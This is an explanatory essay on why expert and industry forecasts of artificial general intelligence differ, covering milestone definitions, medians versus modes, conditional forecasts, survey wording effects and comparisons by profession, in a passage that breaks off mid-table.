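# Why forecasts of AGI differ: closeness to the AI industry, narrow successes and breadth of ability

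## The size of the disagreement and the two proposed explanations

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats skilled people across most kinds of work. Researchers and companies disagree about the exact test for it, and the choice of test changes the date a forecaster gives. A forecast of its arrival is called a timeline, which is one person's probability distribution over when AGI, or some other stated milestone, will arrive. Published forecasts usually reduce the timeline to a median, the year by which the person thinks the chance of arrival reaches 50%. A group's median is the middle answer among its members.

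In late 2026, well-informed people's median forecasts for AGI range from 2027 to the middle of the century. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has some of the shortest timelines. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all thought a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. A company with such a system would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *The Wall Street Journal* in October that AGI was two to three years away. In June he had said three to five years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three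 Years* that by AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

The longest timelines come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, members of the public and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with top records in past forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a prediction, falls between the extremes, as does the view of Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. The podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median for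 full automation as 2040.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Date of forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that replaces a company's human researchers | Likely in 2027, if nobody slows development | 10 November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 10 November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
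| Demis Hassabis | AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Two to three years, so late 2028 to late 2029 | October 2026 | 澎湃新闻 |
| Metaculus forecasters | First "general AI system" under the site's own test | Median November 2030; middle half of the distribution March 2028 to October 2036 | Second half of 2026 | Metaculus |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | November 2026 | Patel |
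| LEAP superforecasters | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2047 | April to May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050, middle half 2039 to 2065 | April to May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |

### How similar timelines give distant medians

Some of this spread comes from summarizing a whole probability distribution as a single year. Suppose Ana and Ben both think that AGI will come either soon, because present methods are enough, or after a long period of further work whose length nobody can predict. For both of them, the probability that AGI has arrived rises steeply until the end of 2030 and then by half a percentage point a year. Ana puts it at 52% by the end of 2030, so Ana's median is 2030. Ben puts it at 40% by then, and it takes another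 twenty years to rise the remaining ten points to 50%, so Ben's median is 2050.

Ana and Ben distribute 88 of every 100 points of probability identically, but a newspaper reporting their medians would say that one expects AGI in four years and the other in twenty-four. The gap between two medians roughly equals the gap in probability divided by the slope of the cumulative probability curve near 50%, so where the slope is shallow, a modest difference in probability puts the medians decades apart. Similarly, someone whose median moves by ten years may have shifted only a few points of probability.

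Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project are a real but less extreme example of such a pair. They estimated the chance that an "intelligence explosion", a runaway loop of AI improving AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Patel, who had expected a debate, wrote that both thought this was not a huge difference. Yet Kokotajlo expects superintelligence (AI well beyond the best humans) in 2027, and Erdil's median forecast for full automation is thirteen years later.

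Readers can also confuse a median with a mode, the single most likely year. When a distribution has an early peak and a long tail of later years, its median is later than its mode. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story of superhuman AI arriving in 2027, and many readers took the title for the authors' median. The authors later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat longer. Eli Lifland's median for AGI at the time was 2031, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*.

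The gap between the ends of the table, though, is too large to be an effect of summary statistics. The LEAP dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80% likely. If a single person had given the panel's medians, that person would see about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and an even chance only by the late 2050s. The AI Futures authors give 35–65% before 2028 for a milestone that sounds, if anything, harder. Either the two groups have different events in mind or they hold very different beliefs about the world.

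### The movement of the Metaculus median

Forecasts also change, sometimes by many years, so a comparison should give the date of each one. Metaculus has the longest continuous record, with forecasters answering the same question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), since August 2020. Their median in 2020 was 50 years away, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. By early 2025 the median had fallen to April 2030, with a middle 50% range of October 2026 to April 2038, according to a copy of the question page from that time. The page showed a later median of October 2033 in October 2025, and 80,000 Hours still reported 2033 in February 2026. The newest figure is November 2030.

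After nearly two years of news, the median is about where it was at the start of 2025. The middle half of the distribution has narrowed from eleven and a half years to eight and a half, so the forecasters have become somewhat surer.

The forecast for a companion question about a weaker form of general AI moved faster. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the predicted date moved from 2050 in early 2020 to October 2042 and then to January 2026. The question is still open after that date, and the median is now September 2027. The January 2026 forecast was too early, but the miss is small compared with the 24 years by which the forecast had shortened since early 2020.

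80,000 Hours also criticizes the main Metaculus question because the people who answer it seem unusually interested in AI. Its other complaint is that the test includes robotics, which lags, but leaves out long independent projects and original scientific insight.

### Closeness to the AI companies

One common explanation of the gap is based on who makes the short forecasts. Many of the best-known ones come from the heads of AI companies and from people in the hub, meaning the San Francisco Bay Area and the companies, evaluators and forecasting groups centred there, with smaller counterparts in cities such as London. This explanation has two versions, which have opposite implications for readers.

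The unflattering explanation is that people close to the AI industry absorb short timelines from their surroundings. Their colleagues and friends expect AGI soon, so a long timeline starts to sound naive, and company leaders also have investors to please. If this is right, readers should discount these people's forecasts. The other explanation is that they have evidence others lack, because they use new models before release and see the tools change their own work. In that case, their forecasts deserve more weight. 80,000 Hours accepts part of each explanation. Its review describes company leaders as selected for optimism and tempted to hype, but also as the people with the best view of the next generation of systems.

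Selection complicates both versions. People who already expect AGI soon have a strong reason to work on it, so AI companies would fill with people who hold that view even without any influence from colleagues or private evidence. Two groups of superforecasters show how hard it is to separate these possibilities. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record and a much deeper interest in AI, gave about 28% by 2030 on the same definition. Samotsvety's members may have expected AGI earlier because they knew more, or they may have studied AI because they already thought it mattered. The release of ChatGPT between the two surveys may also have contributed to the difference.

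The three accounts do make different predictions:

- If surroundings do the work, people's timelines should shorten after they move to the hub, even when they learn nothing new about AI there. Staff with no access to unreleased models should have timelines as short as those of the staff who build them.
- If private evidence does the work, insiders should be more accurate about the next year or two, and outsiders should move towards them once the public can use the same models.
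- If selection does the work, people's timelines should have been short before they took the job and should change little afterwards.

Defenders of the private-evidence version tend to overlook that early access to a model gives insiders a head start of only months. That can explain why an insider changes their mind in spring and an outsider in autumn, but it can hardly explain a gap between forecasts of 2027 and 2050 unless what insiders see in those months settles when AGI will arrive.

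People in or close to the AI industry disagree with one another about dates. Hassabis and Erdil work for the same company, and their dates are more than ten years apart, though for differently worded milestones. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI systems" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written by a researcher in AI safety, a field close to the industry, gives reasons to doubt that forecast. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* shows that Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. A year later, Lifland was among the authors expecting automated AI researchers in 2027. Someone who was only echoing the people around them would probably not have spent 2025 moving to later dates. None of these cases rules out a milder influence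 that shifts everybody's starting point by a few years and leaves plenty of room to disagree.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while company leaders had been only a little too optimistic. This favours the explanation that people close to the industry have private evidence over the explanation that they have absorbed its enthusiasm. But anyone with a short timeline looks accurate when progress is fast, whatever their reasons.

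### Narrow successes and breadth of ability

The other explanation is that forecasters look at different evidence. AI has had its most striking successes on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can easily check, such as code that must pass tests. According to this explanation, forecasters who expect AGI soon see a system master competition mathematics or programming and assume the rest of human work will follow. Those who expect it later look at breadth, the number of different kinds of real work a system can do reliably, and find it growing much more slowly.

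The LEAP answers fit this rather well. The panel also forecast the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. This is the length of software task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The median superforecaster expected models to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the public by 2037. So superforecasters and experts both expect AI to handle a full day's programming about twenty years before it reaches AGI.

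The experts may even have underestimated the pace of progress in programming. When the survey opened, the 80% horizon was an hour and a half, and they expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. People who extrapolate from coding will think this should move the 2050 date much earlier, but those who care about breadth can leave it unchanged, since they never took coding as a guide to other abilities.

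Although the panel's experts forecast late dates for AGI, they gave, on average, a 70% chance that by 2040 AI's effect on society would be at least on the scale of electricity's.

If this explanation is right, the two camps should largely agree about next year's scores in coding and mathematics but disagree about what those scores imply for work in a law office or a hospital. New coding results should shift the forecasts of people with short timelines but barely change those of people with long timelines. AI should also keep lagging on work that can't be checked automatically, even as it improves on work that can. The explanation would be much less plausible if AI's ability at messy, varied work rose along with its coding ability, or if forecasters with short timelines turned out to base their forecasts on broad evidence.

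The first of these predictions has been partly tested, with mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence, a concept similar to AGI, before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores, for example on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. So the camps disagree partly about narrow progress itself. But someone can expect high scores and still have a long timeline because they doubt that benchmarks track progress towards AGI. Epoch AI gives this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the start-up Mechanize.

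There are two reasons to be careful before accusing anyone of careless generalising. First, Hassabis pays plenty of attention to breadth. In remarks quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he described current systems as "surprisingly weak and flawed in other areas", and then said AGI was probably three to five years away. Second, although the AI Futures forecast relies on evidence about coding, it does not assume that coding skill carries over directly to other jobs, so it is consistent with a brilliant programming system being a poor lawyer today. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes METR's time horizon as flawed but still the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. Kokotajlo told Patel that once AI automates AI research, progress will probably speed up a lot and the limitations of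 current systems will disappear fairly quickly.

### The order of the checks

Both explanations could be partly true, and each may apply to some forecasters and not others. When two forecasts are decades apart, it helps to take the questions in order, because an early answer sometimes makes the later ones unnecessary.

1. Do the forecasts concern the same event? One person can sensibly give 2028 for automated AI research and 2040 for the automation of all work. It also helps to know whether each figure is a median or a mode, and what conditions come with it, such as "if nobody slows development" or "if it arrives before 2100".
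2. Does the remaining gap follow place, employer and profession? If it does, the next thing to find out is whether people's timelines changed after they got close to the companies or were short already.
3. How far does success in coding and mathematics extend to other work? Tests on different kinds of task bear on this, and so does what happens when ordinary firms put AI to use.
4. If the other abilities do not follow directly, would automated AI research supply them? Erdil and Kokotajlo part mainly here.
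5. Who has been right so far? This comes last because the record covers only a few years of progress, and a person can be right about those and wrong about AGI.

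## Checking that two forecasts describe the same event

People who talk about AI timelines can mean different things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events that a timeline might refer to, including the development of a system with particular abilities, some effect on the physical world, the moment AI takes over AI research, and human extinction. Suppose two people agree exactly about what AI will be able to do each year, but one is forecasting when AI will have certain abilities and the other when it will replace workers. The second person will give a later date, because firms take time to buy, test and trust new tools.

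The best-known forecasts are mostly about what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. They still differ in how many kinds of work the AI must handle, how well it must do that work, and how much it may cost.

### What each milestone requires

The AI Futures Project uses a ladder of milestones. Kokotajlo and colleagues define the lowest rung, the Automated Coder, and the highest, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027, comes between them. The broadest definitions come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among people who publish at top AI venues. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported the 2023 edition. In rough order of breadth, the milestones are:

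| Milestone | Work the AI must do | How well | Cost and availability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Software engineering at an AI company | The company would sooner lay off all its human engineers than stop using AI for this work | No stated limit | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| SAR | AI research | The company would sooner rely on AI alone than on the best humans without AI | No stated limit | Lifland and colleagues |
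| First "general AI system" | A long conversation, exam questions in many subjects, programming problems and a robotic assembly task | Fixed pass marks | One publicly announced system must do all four | Metaculus |
| LEAP's AGI | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Better than a professional at the 90th percentile in 2025 | On sale, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Forecasting Research Institute |
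| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | At least as well as top human experts | No stated limit | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Grace and colleagues |
| Full automation of labor | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers | Grace and colleagues |

Metaculus sets four wide-ranging conditions for AGI, from a two-hour Turing test to building a model car from written instructions, but all are tests rather than jobs. An AI could pass all four and still be unable to do most remote work, as 80,000 Hours points out. On the other hand, slow progress in robotics could delay the date when an AI passes all four. The Metaculus median could therefore be too early or too late as a guide to AGI in the ordinary sense, and it's hard to say which.

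LEAP's definition is demanding because it covers every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but fell short of air traffic controllers would not meet it. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's post summarizes the definition differently, as "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which requires more skill but less breadth.

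TED-AI requires more skill than LEAP's AGI does, since in a field like mathematics the best people are far better than those at the 90th percentile. LEAP's definition is stricter about price and availability. If a company built a TED-AI and kept it for its own use, that would meet the AI Futures Project's milestone but not LEAP's.

Labels don't show whether two forecasts describe the same event. "AGI" in the AI Futures Project's own charts means TED-AI, so a newspaper that reports the project's SAR forecast as "AGI in 2027" has the wrong milestone. "High-level machine intelligence" has also meant different things. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* uses the phrase for machines that beat the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks, which is much easier than beating human workers at every task. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that a 2019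 follow-up to its survey also reworded the definition.

Company leaders often give no definition. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, collects some of their predictions. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, but he gave no test for it. When someone wrote in August 2025 that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, Elon Musk replied that the estimate was "about right". Musk's forecast covers adoption as well as ability, so it is a much bolder claim than a forecast of TED-AI for the same year.

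How much these distinctions matter depends on a forecaster's other beliefs. Mowshowitz expects that a company with an SAR would use it to build better AI and quickly reach TED-AI. Forecasters who agree would date the two milestones months apart, while those who disagree could date them decades apart.

### Two similar questions with answers 69 years apart

ESPAI provides the best evidence of how much wording can matter. Its autumn 2023 survey had 2,778 participating researchers. One group of 1,714 estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached a 50% probability in 2047. Another 774 estimated the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116.

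An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The two groups of respondents didn't differ in any obvious way either, since the questions each person saw were assigned at random, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. Earlier editions found the same gap. In 2022 the dates were 2060 for all tasks and 2164 for all occupations.

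Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the difference, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". The others may have allowed for wars or other disasters, though this would add 69 years only if they thought such disasters very likely.

Some respondents may have thought about adoption, even though the instructions for both questions were to consider feasibility, not adoption. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same mistake when it describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment. Other respondents may have pictured physical labour when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

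The remaining suggestion is that the examples influenced the answers. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job that would be among the last to be automated. Respondents who have just named a job that might not be automated for a century will find it hard to say that machines will be able to do all jobs in twenty-five years.

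This last explanation looks the most promising, because the survey contains other signs that people give later dates when they think about something specific. According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent gave AI only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, while the forecast for "every task" reached 25% in the early 2030s. These answers are inconsistent, because an AI that could do every task could also do AI research. Robotics can't explain the gap, since AI research is mostly desk work. Respondents also expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems, three years longer than to become able to do every task.

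The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents gave a probability for each of several fixed years, and the other half gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities. The 50% point for high-level machine intelligence was 34 years away under the first method and 17 years away under the second. The headline date of 2047 comes from weighting the two methods equally, and nobody knows which is more accurate.

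The two surveys also combine answers differently. For ESPAI, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's three points and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. LEAP reports the median panelist's answer. It would be a mistake to draw any conclusion from the three-year gap between ESPAI's 2047 and LEAP's 2050.

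These ESPAI forecasts are all out of date. Respondents gave them in 2023, and the forecast for when machines could do every task had moved thirteen years closer in the previous year alone. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", has since reported the results of the 2024 edition, but even those answers are two years old. The 2023 survey is still useful for showing the size of the wording effect, which is three times the gap between a forecast of 2027 and one of 2050.

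Wording may not explain the gap between 2027 and 2050. Most ESPAI respondents were probably thinking about these questions for the first time, with a few minutes for each. Someone who has spent years building a forecasting model should be less swayed by seeing some occupations listed first.

### Forecasts that assume AGI will arrive

LEAP's forecast of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. Reading it as the year by which the median expert thinks AGI is as likely as not leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

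To remove the condition, multiply the conditional probability by the 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 at all:

P(AGI by year *t*) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year *t*, if it arrives before 2100)

The experts' conditional forecast reaches 25% in 2039, 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. Multiplying each figure by 0.8 gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so the date is about 2057.

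The result is approximate, partly because it assumes the probability rises at a constant rate between 2050 and 2065. If it rises faster at the start of that period, which seems likely for a distribution with a long tail, the date should be a little earlier.

The more serious problem is that the 80% and the 2050 are medians from a group, and the same person need not have given both. Suppose a panel has three members:

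| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | AGI by 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | AGI by 2050, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Dev | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Emma | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. But the median of the three overall forecasts is 50%, so the panel's true median date is 2050 and needs no correction. With other answers, multiplying the medians could overstate the chance instead. Calculating LEAP's unconditional median requires the individual responses. Until someone does that, "the 2050s" is a safer description of it than 2057.

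### Forecasts of what a panel will say

LEAP's panelists also had to predict one another's judgments, because the date they gave is the year when they expect more than half of the panel to agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute wants forecasts that it can score, and a panel vote provides a result even when people still disagree about what counts as AGI. But the vote could come some time after AGI arrives. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, and expects colleagues to dispute for five years whether it meets the standard in every occupation, should answer 2045.

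Another LEAP question shows how easily this kind of wording can mislead. In *Introducing LEAP*, published in November 2025, the institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. Commenters then pointed out that the panelists had not given a probability. They had estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for what had happened.

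The share of a panel expected to vote for an outcome can differ from the probability of that outcome. One commenter compared this to an election forecast, in which a candidate expected to get 55% of the vote might have an 80% chance of winning. A panelist might think there is a 25% chance of rapid progress, and that 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. This panelist would expect an average share of 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10%, or 30%. Another panelist might be certain that progress will be moderate but expect 30% of the panel to call it rapid. Both would write down 30, though the first puts the chance of rapid progress at 25% and the second at zero.

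The institute accepted the criticism and corrected both the post and the full report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The experts' own probabilities for that scenario are still unknown, because nobody asked for them. It is also unclear how many panelists realized they were being asked to predict the panel's answers. The 23% figure still appears in summaries as the experts' probability of something like AGI by 2030, but it shouldn't be used that way.

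LEAP's AGI question doesn't have this defect. LEAP asked for the probability that most panelists will agree, so the 80% is a real probability, though of a vote's outcome.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Lifland and colleagues expect an SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". How much that assumption matters depends on the chance of a slowdown, which readers have to estimate themselves. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance of an SAR arriving in 2027 if nobody slows development, and a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule 2027 out. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 60%, or 45%, which makes a 2027 arrival slightly less likely than not.

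The authors argue in the same post that it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or pace the development of frontier AI. If governments or companies followed this recommendation, an SAR would come later, but the forecast would not have been wrong. Mowshowitz also considers collective action by companies or governments possible, and says it would lengthen timelines.

Forecasts that assume no substantial slowdown are harder to score. If 2028 begins without an SAR, critics will say the forecast failed, and its defenders may say that a pause or new safety rule counted as a substantial slowdown. Forecasters could avoid much of that argument by saying in advance how long a slowdown must last to count, and publishing an unconditional probability next to the conditional one.

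The Forecasting Research Institute's post mentions no such assumption for LEAP, so its panelists may have allowed for regulation and pauses when choosing their dates. A panelist who expected heavy regulation could give a later date than the AI Futures authors while agreeing with them about the technology.

### Putting two forecasts on the same footing

A reader with two forecasts to compare can get most of the way with a few steps:

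1. Replace "AGI" with the definition behind it. Note which jobs it covers, how good the AI must be, any limit on cost, and whether someone has to be using it.
2. Turn both forecasts into a probability for the same year. This is better than comparing medians, and it forces any "if it arrives before 2100" into the open.
3. Find out whether the forecaster assumed that nobody would slow development. If so, ask how likely they think a slowdown is.
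4. Check what would decide the question: the event, a fixed test or a vote.
5. For a group, check how the researchers combined the answers.
6. Use forecasts from the same month where possible.

The widest gap, between the AI Futures forecasters and LEAP's experts, remains after these checks. If the LEAP panel's 20% chance by 2039 builds up evenly from the date of the survey, only two or three percentage points fall before the end of 2027, while Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI a 35–65% chance by then.

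The forecasts remain far apart even after generous allowances for the differences in wording. If LEAP's panelists expect the panel to take five years to recognise AGI, their 20% applies to 2034, and their chance for the end of 2027 rises to about 4%. If the AI Futures forecasters also see a one-in-three chance of a slowdown that rules out 2027, their range falls to 23–43%. The low end of that range is still more than five times the LEAP panelists' 4%. TED-AI is also harder to reach than LEAP's AGI in most respects, so correcting for the definitions would probably widen the gap again.

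The two forecasts were also made at different times, which explains a little more of the gap. LEAP's survey closed in May 2026, six months before the AI Futures team moved its forecast to 2027. As late as August, Kokotajlo, who has the shortest timelines in the group, gave an SAR only an even chance of arriving before 2029. The remaining gap is still more than twenty years, and it must come from different beliefs about AI.

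Hassabis and the AI Futures forecasters both predict broad cognitive milestones, and their dates are only a year or two apart, so there is little disagreement to explain. Definitions may explain much of the difference of about twenty years between Metaculus and LEAP, because an AI could pass the Metaculus tests long before it met LEAP's standard of outperforming professionals in every desk job.

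## Comparing forecasts by place, employer and profession

The AI Futures forecasters and LEAP's experts disagree about AI itself, and such beliefs may vary with where people live, their employer and their profession. The AI Futures Project is part of the hub, while most of LEAP's experts are professors or policy researchers.

Surveys have compared different kinds of forecaster for more than a decade and have found surprisingly little difference between professions. People who chose to work on AGI, or on AI's dangers, differ more clearly from other researchers. Neither pattern explains why anyone has a short timeline, and very few surveys compare people inside the hub with people outside it.

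### Professions on the LEAP panel

LEAP asks people in different jobs the same questions, so their forecasts can be compared directly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the panel's first three surveys, from 2025. At least one survey was completed by each of 339 experts: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also included 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Most questions were about narrower topics than AGI, such as how much of their working time Americans would spend using generative AI in 2030.

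Four professions form six pairs, so the 68 forecasts on which a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress give 408 comparisons. Of these, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20. Many of the comparisons overlap because the same people answered related questions, so the 12 or so extra may not reflect real differences between the professions. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the result casts doubt on the popular idea that economists are sceptics and AI company employees are optimists.

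The comparison casts some doubt, but with only 68 to 119 people in each profession, it could easily miss a real difference. For scale, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, and the median member of the public expected 10%. By a rough calculation, a comparison of two groups the size of LEAP's economists and industry staff would detect a gap that large about five times in six, but a gap half as large only about one time in three. So a difference that large between economists and industry staff is unlikely, but a moderate one could well exist.

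The panel's categories also fit the hub explanation poorly. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The policy group includes staff of both Epoch AI, which is close to the AI companies, and the Brookings Institution, which isn't. If the hub shortens timelines, it would shorten some in each group, and comparing the groups would hide much of the effect.

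People at the leading AI labs were also less willing to take part, making up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving lab employees' answers more weight, along with similar corrections for continent, age and other traits, and the results barely changed. This is weaker evidence than it seems that lab employees forecast like everyone else, because a small group with unusual views has little effect on a median. Even if every lab employee gave a faster forecast than the panel's median, doubling their share from 8% to 16% would only move the median from about the 46th to the 40th percentile of everyone else's answers, counting from the fastest.

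Superforecasters differed from experts a little more than the professions differed from one another. Their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases, predicted slower progress in 26% and faster progress in 4%. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. But superforecasters expected faster progress in drug discovery, with AI-discovered drugs bringing in 45% of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%.

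A forecasting tournament in 2022 had found the same order. Participants estimated how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to agree by 2050 that AGI exists. The median estimate was 20.5% among superforecasters and 45.5% among experts, though no more than 15 experts answered. By spring 2026 the order had reversed, at least for AGI, with superforecasters giving 2047 and experts 2050. Because the difference changed direction within four years, it is unlikely to reflect something permanent about either group.

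The Forecasting Research Institute's post on the 2026 survey gives those AGI dates for experts as a whole and does not break them down by profession.

### Disagreement within a profession

LEAP's experts usually gave three numbers for a quantity: a median, a value they thought it had a 25% chance of falling below, and a value they thought it had a 75% chance of falling below. Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's numbers, pooled the curves, and split the total variance in two:

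total variance = average variance within each expert's curve + variance between the experts' means

The first term measures how unsure individual experts are, and the second measures how much they disagree with each other. Across all such questions, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement for 51%. Among members of the public, individual uncertainty accounted for only 37%, so they were more certain relative to how much they disagreed.

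Since forecasts hardly differ between professions, nearly all of the experts' disagreement must be between people in the same line of work. Two economists typically disagree about as much as an economist and an industry researcher do. So knowing that a forecast came from "a leading economist" or "an AI researcher" is little help in guessing whether it is early or late.

Individual uncertainty is just as important for the gap between 2027 and 2050. The middle half of the typical LEAP expert's probability distribution for the arrival of AGI spans 26 years, slightly more than the 23-year gap.

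### Economists and AI company staff on the same scenarios

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing AGI forecasts by employer. It reports a survey, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, of 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Everyone read three scenarios for AI in 2030 and estimated how likely experts were to pick each as the best match for what had happened. In the "rapid" scenario, which is close to AGI with capable robots added, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now.

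Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. Karger and colleagues combined the company staff and policy researchers into one group of AI experts. The middle half of that group gave answers between 5% and 20%, compared with 7% to 20% for the economists. So people who work on AI seemed no more likely than economists to expect near-AGI by 2030, though a sample this size could miss a small difference.

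These answers also show how unusual the AI Futures forecasters are. They see a 35–65% chance of AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. In every group Karger and colleagues surveyed, about three quarters of people gave the rapid scenario a 25% chance or less, even though it had three more years to happen. That scenario is harder to reach because it includes robots, and the survey ended nine months before the AI Futures update, but neither difference seems enough to explain the gap. Even if the AI Futures forecasters got their beliefs from the AI industry, most people in the industry don't seem to share them.

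The groups disagreed more about the consequences. If the rapid scenario came true, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert expected 5.3%. Even so, forecasts varied much more within each group than between groups.

This survey's weakness is its sample. The survey took eight hours on average, and only 147 (3%) of the 4,866 experts invited completed it. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists by experience and continent, but there were too few company staff to do the same for them. AI engineers willing to spend that long forecasting labour force participation may not be typical of their profession.

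### People who chose to work on AGI

An older survey found a clearer difference between groups, and it had little to do with the Bay Area. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, wrote to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies. They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They then asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of that. The median answers were:

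| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | Far beyond humans within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People at two AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 90% |
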